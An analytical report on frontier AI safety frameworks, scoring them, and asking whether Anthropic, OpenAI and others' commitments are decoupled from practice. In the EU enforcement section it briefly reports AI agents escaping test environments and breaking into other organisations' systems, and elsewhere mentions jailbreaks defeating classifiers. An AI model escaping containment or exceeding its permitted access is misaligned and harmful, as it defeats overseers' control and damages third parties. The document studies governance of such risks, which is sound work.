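# Are frontier AI safety frameworks decoupled from practice? Critiques of responsible scaling policies

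## What the frameworks promise, who can enforce them, and what decoupling means

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of the most advanced AI models describes how it will check them for catastrophic risks and what it will do about any it finds. The risks are that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, automates attacks on critical infrastructure, or escapes its developer's control. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Twelve companies had one by the end of 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

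No law required AI companies to have safety frameworks when they first wrote them. Critics argue that the frameworks have little effect on what the companies do, a condition sociologists call decoupling. Whether that term fits depends on what the companies promised.

### The if-then commitment

The core of a framework is the if-then commitment. If a model has a specified dangerous capability, specified safeguards must be in place.

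For example, until February 2026, Anthropic's policy had a capability threshold for models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model that reached the threshold needed safeguards known as AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. These included classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic first switched these safeguards on in May 2025.

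The scheme works only if someone can tell when the "if" condition has been met, and this has proved harder than Anthropic expected. When Anthropic (2026) explained the third version of its policy, it reported that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

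The three companies build on this idea differently:

- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) began as a promise "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, in the words of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Version 3.0, of February 2026, ended the unilateral promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry.
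- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its second version of April 2025, has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model at High needs safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development as well.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "Critical Capability Levels". Version 3.0, of September 2025, has separate levels for misuse, for machine-learning research and for misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

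### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a common pledge along these lines, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including all three above, agreed to it at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. AGORA has an archive copy of the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Each company promised to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how it chose them, and to give specific examples. The signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. If a company cannot keep the risks below its thresholds, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carry out the pledge, and to publish a framework by the next summit, held in Paris in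 February 2025.

Under the pledge, each company chooses its own thresholds, with "input from trusted actors", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or give away too much of commercial value. It may also change its approach, as long as it explains why in public. A company that does so has not broken this part of the pledge, however much weaker its new framework is. The pledge contains no penalty and names no body that could hear a complaint.

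### What decoupling means

The idea of decoupling comes from Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), which asks why organisations everywhere acquire similar departments, policies and programmes. It argues that organisations often adopt these structures because society regards them as proper and modern. Having them brings legitimacy and resources whether or not they help to coordinate work, which had been the usual explanation for them.

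But following such rules strictly often makes work less efficient. So organisations let a gap open between their formal structure and what people do each day, which is called decoupling. They rely on what Meyer and Rowan called "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection. This can happen without anyone lying, and the staff who write a policy may fully believe in it.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguished two kinds of decoupling. In policy-practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a policy but does not act on it. In means-ends decoupling, it acts on the policy, but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. They thought means-ends decoupling had become more common and more consequential, because growing demands for accountability push organisations to bring practice into line with policy even where nobody can tell whether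 the policy works. They expected such organisations to become more complex internally, reform themselves constantly, and divert resources from their core goals.

This kind of decoupling seems likely with catastrophic AI risk. The frameworks exist to prevent events that are rare or have never happened, so nobody can count the disasters a safeguard averted.

Some researchers have applied the concept to AI companies. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) uses both kinds of decoupling to study ethics workers in technology companies, and *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how such workers can narrow the gap. Both papers are about corporate ethics work in general, and few writers have used the term for frontier safety frameworks. Most critics make the same charge in other words, calling a document vague or accusing a company of breaking its promise or changing the standards it set for itself.

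### Four complaints, and what would show each

Some of these accusations are in tension, since a company can hardly break a promise that commits it to nothing. Bromley and Powell's terms cover only some of them. Broken promises are policy-practice decoupling, and faithful compliance that leaves the risk high is means-ends decoupling. Weak wording and convenient revision fit neither term well, because both close the gap between policy and practice by making the policy less demanding.

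**The text commits to little.** A careful reading of a framework can settle whether this critique is right, by checking whether the company "will" or "may" act, who decides, whether an outsider could measure the threshold, and what follows if the safeguards are not ready. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the framework's provisions by whom they address and whether they demand, encourage or merely allow an action, and reaches the conclusion in its title. That finding is only about the document, and OpenAI may do much more than its text requires.

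**Conduct departs from the text.** To show this, a critic needs a provision that was in force on a particular date and an act or omission that contradicts it, such as a skipped evaluation or a model released without its required report. Outsiders can check what a company publishes but rarely what it does internally, so much of the evidence has to come from missing documents, leaks and the companies' own admissions. Anthropic's public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still includes an admission from October 2024 that the company had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline.

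**The text is revised to fit conduct.** The same log entry shows how easily these complaints overlap. In the policy it published with that admission, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed and lower-quality tests, which may well be true. A change deserves suspicion when it loosens a rule the company has just broken or is about to break, and when the stated reason does not rest on new evidence. Frequent revision is weaker evidence of a problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions from September 2023 to July 2026, which matches the perpetual reform Bromley and Powell predicted but would also be expected of a company that is learning as it goes.

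**Conduct follows the text, but risk stays high.** Evidence for this could be a serious incident at a company that had followed its own rules, a required safeguard that testers easily defeat, or a major threat the framework leaves out. This is the hardest of the four to establish, since a year without a catastrophe could reflect good safeguards or luck. METR (2025) published a template framework based mainly on European and Californian requirements, but warned that it did not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". If METR is right, a company could follow that template fully and still leave risks too high.

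### Who can act on a breach

All four complaints would matter less if someone outside the company could force it to keep its commitments. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a definition of accountability with three conditions: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and judged the companies' voluntary commitments the weakest in institutional design. The ratings are one analyst's judgment, but the weakness is hard to dispute on the third condition, because a purely voluntary framework gives no outside body the power to punish a breach.

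But the law has started to supply that power. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for catastrophic risk. The words "comply with" turn a company's own statements into a legal duty. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A violation, which includes breaking one's own framework, can cost a developer up to $1 million. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty, although a watchdog group has already accused OpenAI of a breach.

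New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), it will require large developers to publish and implement a framework, describe in detail how they test for catastrophic capabilities, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's Attorney General will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. But the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so as of December 2026 nobody can be fined under it. There is no federal equivalent. OpenAI proposed one in June 2026 that would codify the state laws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

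The European Union has gone further than California. Its AI Act places binding duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet them. Signing is voluntary, but Zhang and colleagues note that a company that does not sign must show equivalent compliance by other means. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their models have not reached. They must also base decisions to develop, release or use a model on whether the risk is acceptable, a requirement quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). Signatories must therefore justify going ahead with a model, in addition to describing their approach and sticking to it, as California asks.

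The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office since August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales, a far more serious threat to a large developer than a $1 million fine.

These powers are being tested for the first time. In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient and asked both for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

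The Act may not apply, because it exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but legal experts had questioned that reading in October. If the experts are right, the Commission's powers would be weakest inside the laboratory, before a model reaches the market.

### Two sets of documents

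Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded to these laws by publishing a second document. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. It said the document would serve as its framework under that law and other regulations, while the RSP "will remain our voluntary safety policy". In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of its framework under the European Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements.

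Companies have ordinary reasons to keep their legal and voluntary documents separate. The two do not cover quite the same risks. OpenAI's compliance document includes the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" in its RSP for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A company can also revise a voluntary policy as the science changes, without lawyers having to check each revision against several statutes.

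SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its "frontier AI framework", and both companies have said which document that is. On a plain reading, a promise that appears only in the RSP or the Preparedness Framework is therefore not enforceable under that provision, a consequence neither company dwells on. The Attorney General might be able to act indirectly, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. That rule would cover a company that claimed to be keeping a promise while breaking it, but probably not one that dropped the promise openly. OpenAI's case is a little less clear-cut, because its compliance document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company governs deployment, and a lawyer could argue that this brings those details within the law.

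Anthropic has argued that SB 53 ensures companies cannot abandon their commitments "quietly". A developer can still materially change its legal framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may even encourage developers to promise less, since the state can fine a company for breaking any firm promise in that framework.

OpenAI's rules for its most dangerous models show how a commitment in one document can be less explicit in the other. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches a Critical threshold, whether or not it plans to release the model. In the Frontier Governance Framework, it explicitly commits only to not deploying a model whose remaining risk is too high. It implies a similar condition for continuing development but does not say what happens if a model fails to meet it.

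## How outside raters scored the frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Several outside groups have graded the public safety frameworks. The most detailed grades come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that researches AI risk management. These grades grew out of an argument that SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, made in 2023, soon after Anthropic published the first framework.

### Thresholds without a stated risk

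Campos had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. Risk managers in these industries first state how much risk they will tolerate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, wants reactor designs to have a theoretical rate of core damage no higher than once in 10,000 years. Engineers then search for ways the plant could fail, estimate how likely and severe each failure is, and add safeguards until the risk falls below the limit.

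Campos argued that responsible scaling policies named dangerous capabilities without first saying what chance of catastrophe the company would accept, or why the risk was tolerable just below the threshold. One threshold under discussion was whether a model could help most people with a life sciences degree make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model could help only 10% of them. Nobody can answer that without a stated risk tolerance, and a company that hasn't stated one can move its threshold without admitting that it now accepts more risk.

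Campos also objected that the policies had no systematic way to look for unexpected dangers, like those behind the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. He attacked a proposal by METR, then called ARC Evals, to let a developer continue development if it was more careful than its rivals. He expected such a clause to destroy the commitments because every developer thinks of itself as the careful one.

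An obvious objection is that nobody knows how to calculate these probabilities for an AI model. Campos accepted that reactors are easier to assess because engineers understand them, but he pointed out that nuclear accidents were also rare and poorly understood in the 1970s, and that the industry got better at estimating their probability by trying. That took a long time, and a number written into a framework today could be little more than a guess. Outsiders could still learn from it how much risk the company considers acceptable, which they can't learn from a capability threshold alone.

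### SaferAI's scores

In December 2025 SaferAI published a study of all twelve existing frameworks, and updated it in early 2026. It scored each framework on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, producing 780 scores. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them against stated limits, reduces them, and governs the whole process. The four areas count equally, but criteria within an area have different weights.

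A framework that does not mention a practice scores 0% for it. A moderate treatment with important gaps scores 50%, and 100% requires the highest possible standard. Firm promises earn more than phrases like "we may consider".

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, which qualifies the company's third place.

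One criterion is whether the company has a dedicated executive risk officer, a role long established in banking and other industries. Anthropic scored 75% because its policy creates a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves training and deployment decisions and oversees how staff implement the policy. It lost marks because the policy is unclear about whether the officer makes these decisions or challenges the people who do. Microsoft, G42 and Cohere each scored 25% for partly similar roles. The other eight companies scored 0%, which was also the median.

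But a company that scores zero on this criterion may still have people overseeing risk, because it may organise the work differently from a bank. OpenAI scored zero for a risk officer but 90% on a separate criterion for its Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and makes recommendations to the leadership.

Two years after Campos's critique, companies had done little in their frameworks to address it. Every company scored below 25% for defining its risk tolerance. OpenAI describes the severe harm it wants to prevent, such as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. No framework sets a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attacks on them. Nine companies scored zero for looking for previously unknown kinds of risk,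 and the other three scored no more than 10%.

SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best provision among its peers on every criterion. This is the study's best defence against the complaint that its benchmark is unrealistic, since companies could score much higher by adopting text their competitors have already published.

The gap is widest in governance, where the best provisions together would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. Other industries have well-tested governance practices that AI companies could adopt. In analysing risk against stated limits, the best provisions together would earn only 39%, perhaps because the methods do not yet exist.

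However, companies may find it easier to copy good text than to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. SaferAI suggested that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to implement them.

The study followed two earlier rounds of ratings. In October 2024, SaferAI looked at all public documents, including research papers and the reports companies publish with their models. In July 2025, it rated no company better than "weak", and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind scored lower than before. Campos said Google did good safety research but made few solid commitments. A SaferAI researcher had already criticised Anthropic's October 2024 policy as vaguer than its predecessor. But SaferAI now counts only the frameworks, so comparisons with the 2024 scores are unreliable.

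Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the February 2026 rewrite. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, and it contains a separate assessment of the newer policy.

### Scorecards that look beyond the text

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch on his own, judged companies on their actions as well as their documents. He last updated the site on September 15, 2025. In a July 2025 version, he scored seven companies in several categories (Stein-Perlman, 2025). On sharing information about incidents, risks and capabilities, Anthropic got 35%, OpenAI 32%, xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13%. On planning for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult, Google DeepMind led with 26%, while Anthropic got 14% and OpenAI 0%.

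A company can have a weaker safety framework than a competitor but a better safety record, so rankings depend on whether raters judge documents or actions. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% overall and Meta 5%, while SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. Meta's framework describes concrete threat scenarios and makes more detailed promises about monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's leaves more to the company's discretion. SaferAI doesn't count safety research or reports on individual models, which broader scorecards reward.

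The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compiles evidence from public sources and a company survey. A panel of seven outside experts then grades the companies in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The table compares the grades in that area with SaferAI's scores. The earlier grades come from the institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025).

| Company | SaferAI, July 2025 | SaferAI, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, December 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
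|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 18% | 16% | D+ | D |

Anthropic's grade rose between the two editions, although it had dropped its unilateral promise to pause in the meantime. The reviewers recommended that Anthropic reverse this decision, and accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of changing the terms of their pause commitments. But they also credited Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and commitments to outside audits.

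Each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute publishes only the average grades, so outsiders can't tell how much the lost promise lowered Anthropic's grade. The panel had also gained a new member since December, so a small change in a grade may have little to do with the company.

Some of the other grades are hard to reconcile. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek are all Chinese companies without a published framework, yet on frameworks Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- and DeepSeek received an F. The institute said that ratings for these companies largely reflect the Chinese regulatory environment, but that does not explain why DeepSeek scored lower than the other two.

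The institute's grades call for caution for two further reasons. Its own reviewers do the grading, but it takes its framework indicators and much of the underlying evidence from SaferAI. The fact that both put Anthropic first and OpenAI second is therefore weaker confirmation than if they had investigated independently. The institute also has strong views of its own. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) quotes its chair, Max Tegmark, as saying that AI companies "are sprinting toward a cliff". In a different part of the index, the institute judges companies on whether they endorse a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, which few companies trying to build superintelligence are likely to do.

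### Who kept the Seoul commitments

Compliance with the Seoul commitments is simpler to test, because the signatories promised to publish a framework by a fixed date. The original sixteen signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. The four that joined later were 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

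Nine days after the February 10, 2025 deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, reported that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It also found the risk thresholds vague across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The tracker's creator advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and described them as one opinionated view.

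Meta published a framework on February 3, a week before the deadline, but The Midas Project still listed it among the companies that had fallen short. xAI had only a draft in February and published its final version in August.

All twelve frameworks had appeared by August 2025, according to METR. The list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives the following picture:

| What they published | Signatories |
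|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| A different kind of document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

IBM summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices. SaferAI counts these two documents as frameworks and Zhang and colleagues do not, so SaferAI lists six companies that broke the promise to publish and Zhang and colleagues report eight. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a framework.

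Even among the twelve, some frameworks lack basic parts of the pledge. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has none.

The other six companies did not necessarily break the pledge, which lets them define thresholds in terms other than capabilities. Still, nineteen months after the summit, fewer than a third of the twenty signatories had published a framework with all three elements. METR's count also records only whether an element is present, so a firm promise to stop and a heavily qualified one count equally.

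Some companies promised a framework and never published one. This is the clearest example of policy-practice decoupling, and outsiders can verify it without leaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind attract most of the criticism, but they published their frameworks well before the deadline.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) found a similar divide when it scored sixteen companies on earlier promises to the US government. The top six, all members of an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum, scored at least 66%. These scores are much higher than SaferAI's partly because they measure whether companies kept their own promises, which can be far easier than meeting standards from the nuclear industry.

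### Why a score cannot settle the charge

A low score from SaferAI supports the complaint that a framework commits the company to little. The score is not evidence of decoupling, because a company with weak commitments may keep all of them. The company may also do more than it promises, since detailed commitments can create legal liability and so give it a reason to put less in writing.

A high score does not rule out decoupling either. SaferAI gave xAI 75% for its commitments to publish information about risks, a score no company exceeded. Yet xAI had released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limitations, although its draft framework had promised to share evaluation results.

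SaferAI's method also does not detect policies that companies follow but that do not work. A company earns credit for having a capability threshold, even if the threshold is so high that a dangerous model would fall below it. It also earns credit for committing to outside audits, without any test of whether the auditors are competent or independent. SaferAI said that judging such things would require internal documents and data on how well the safeguards perform.

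Scores are more useful for showing when a company has weakened its text. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in several places and removed a commitment to let outside experts test its safeguards, so SaferAI lowered xAI's scores. Google DeepMind also lost marks for a revision. SaferAI applied the same criteria to both versions of each framework, so it could show that the promises had become weaker. Neither company had explained its changes, so SaferAI couldn't tell whether they had learned something or wanted more freedom.

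Ratings could encourage decoupling, because a company can raise its score by rewriting its framework even if nothing changes in the laboratory. SaferAI warned that public assessments may lead companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation, which would be decoupling much as Meyer and Rowan described it.

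## Anthropic: from a promise to pause to published risk reports

Anthropic has the highest-rated safety framework, but it has withdrawn the central promise of its original policy. It has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) eight times.

| Version | What the revision did | How Anthropic disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Lengthened the testing interval, replaced fixed tests with flexible ones | Announced and logged, with four admitted lapses |
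| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Added thresholds, dropped a promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Logged with reasons |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard | Logged with reasons, as a "minor revision" |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Ended the unilateral pause commitment, added Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap | Announced with a long explanation |
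| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Redefined the AI research threshold | Logged with reasons, as a minor update |
| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Gave an outside trust more power over external reviews | Logged briefly |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Logged briefly |
| 3.4, July 8, 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold, changed who sees full Risk Reports | Logged with reasons |

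Anthropic logged every revision, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done when SaferAI marked them down for weaker text. But a logged change can still serve the company's interests.

Version 2.0 is an example. Anthropic admitted three lapses besides the late round of tests. It had replaced the policy's placeholder tasks for testing autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first. It had left basic prompting techniques out of some tests, and in one area it had not designed its tests to show the safety margin that the policy called for. Anthropic judged the risk minimal in each case. As with the late tests, it responded to two of these lapses partly by changing the policy's text. It clarified the wording about the tasks and accepted rough forecasts in place of the margin. Critics complain about this pattern, although the old rules may well have been poor ones.

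The most awkwardly timed revision was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which loosened the ASL-3 security standard eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards. Previously, the only insiders the standard excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 also excludes any insider who has, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic cited no new evidence for the change. It reasoned that would-be weapon makers were more likely to get past its safeguards with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats them, than by stealing the weights, and added that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That may be right, but those few employees are the people best placed to do it.

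Later revisions tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. In version 3.3, Anthropic lowered the scale of harm in its threshold for novel weapons from "far beyond" COVID-19 to something comparable, but raised the ability required from significantly helping a team to replacing a scarce world-leading specialist. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to disclose when it has redacted a Risk Report, but lets it show the full version to only 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

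### What version 3.0 changed

The old promise to pause had an exception. In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause.

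Version 3.0 reverses the default. Anthropic previously had to hold back unless it could point to a reckless rival. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), it promises to delay only in two situations, both involving models that could dramatically accelerate research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
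- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It must then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

Neither applies in the most likely kind of race, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless or secretive.

Anthropic took on new reporting duties at the same time. Every three to six months, it must publish a Risk Report that assesses the overall danger from its models and explains whether the benefits justify it. The report must also cover models used only inside the company if they pose significant extra risk. If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, must approve the report. The Trust's independence is limited because the founders and employees together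 can overrule it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of the company's share prospectus.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, and says it will try not to lower one merely because it cannot meet it. By April 2026 it had met two, by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both were easy to meet, since one required starting work and the other writing a document.

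### The argument over the dropped promise

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards. It cited a report by the think tank RAND that found security against the most capable states' top-priority operations was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the higher safety levels weakly, but it said this would betray the policy's purpose. It also argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

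Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change with the same collective-action argument and another about incentives. He said that if declaring a threshold crossed would trigger requirements the company cannot meet, the people making that decision have a reason to say it hasn't been crossed, and that softer consequences make it easier for them to be honest.

The collective-action argument is weaker than it looks, because the escape clause already covered reckless rivals. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and that it had introduced the ASL-3 safeguards on its own at reasonable cost. Its better argument is that the escape clause did not cover safeguards that were impossible. That would justify changing only the requirements nobody could meet, but Anthropic ended the general promise.

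Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes an AI newsletter, and participants in a discussion on the forum LessWrong complained that Anthropic's staff had described the policy as binding. Outsiders had read it similarly. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a mixed assessment of the rewrite, also describes the first version as a commitment to pause.

Anthropic broke no rule by rewriting the policy, since the board could always amend it. The complaint is that people had relied on it. Dario Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how such reliance helps Anthropic, with many recruits joining because of some responsible practice and rivals then taking an interest in it. Meyer and Rowan would recognise this as legitimacy earned through a formal policy. If a promise to pause helped Anthropic recruit people, they have a fair grievance when the company withdraws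 it.

The timing also favours the critics. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed more subjective judgment than it would like. Version 3.0 has no such threshold. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. That is more honest than breaking the promise to pause later, but it meant that Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it could become a serious burden.

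### What the Risk Reports revealed

Anthropic mainly offered Risk Reports in place of its promise to pause. In the first, from February 2026, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research with access to some non-public material and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

The second report, published in August, ran to 186 pages. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is. The company also took a more pessimistic view of chemical and biological risk, and disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which are a central part of the ASL-3 safeguards. If the gap left dangerous requests unscreened, Anthropic's practice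 fell short of its policy for most of a year.

This looks like policy-practice decoupling, though apparently accidental, and the public learned of it because Anthropic published it. Mowshowitz had doubted that Risk Reports would be worth much, but concluded in *Anthropic Risk Report*, "It turns out I was wrong", because Anthropic had revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

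Outside review of the reports has been less independent than version 3.0 suggests. That policy lets formal reviewers publish what they like as long as they protect confidential information. But METR's review of the August section on misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The policy requires a formal review only for heavily redacted reports on the most capable models, so the veto right did not necessarily breach it. Still, readers have to trust a reviewer more when the company could have suppressed an unwelcome review. METR expected future reviews to have different terms.

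### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic reached the threshold at which its earlier promise to pause was meant to apply. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research, because such models could make every other danger arrive sooner and leave less time to prepare.

Anthropic has changed its definition of the threshold twice since February. In version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) instead uses the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. A model would also meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost.

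Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one, which squares the usual annual gain. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, so doubling the rate would require an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year.

Version 3.4 raised the threshold again. Progress must now also be double the fastest extended pace that Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI, and further acceleration must seem likely, not just possible. Anthropic explained that AI might otherwise appear to cross the threshold when it was only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere. The distinction is sensible, but the change took effect on July 8, when the company was close to the threshold and one week before the date that the August Risk Report covers.

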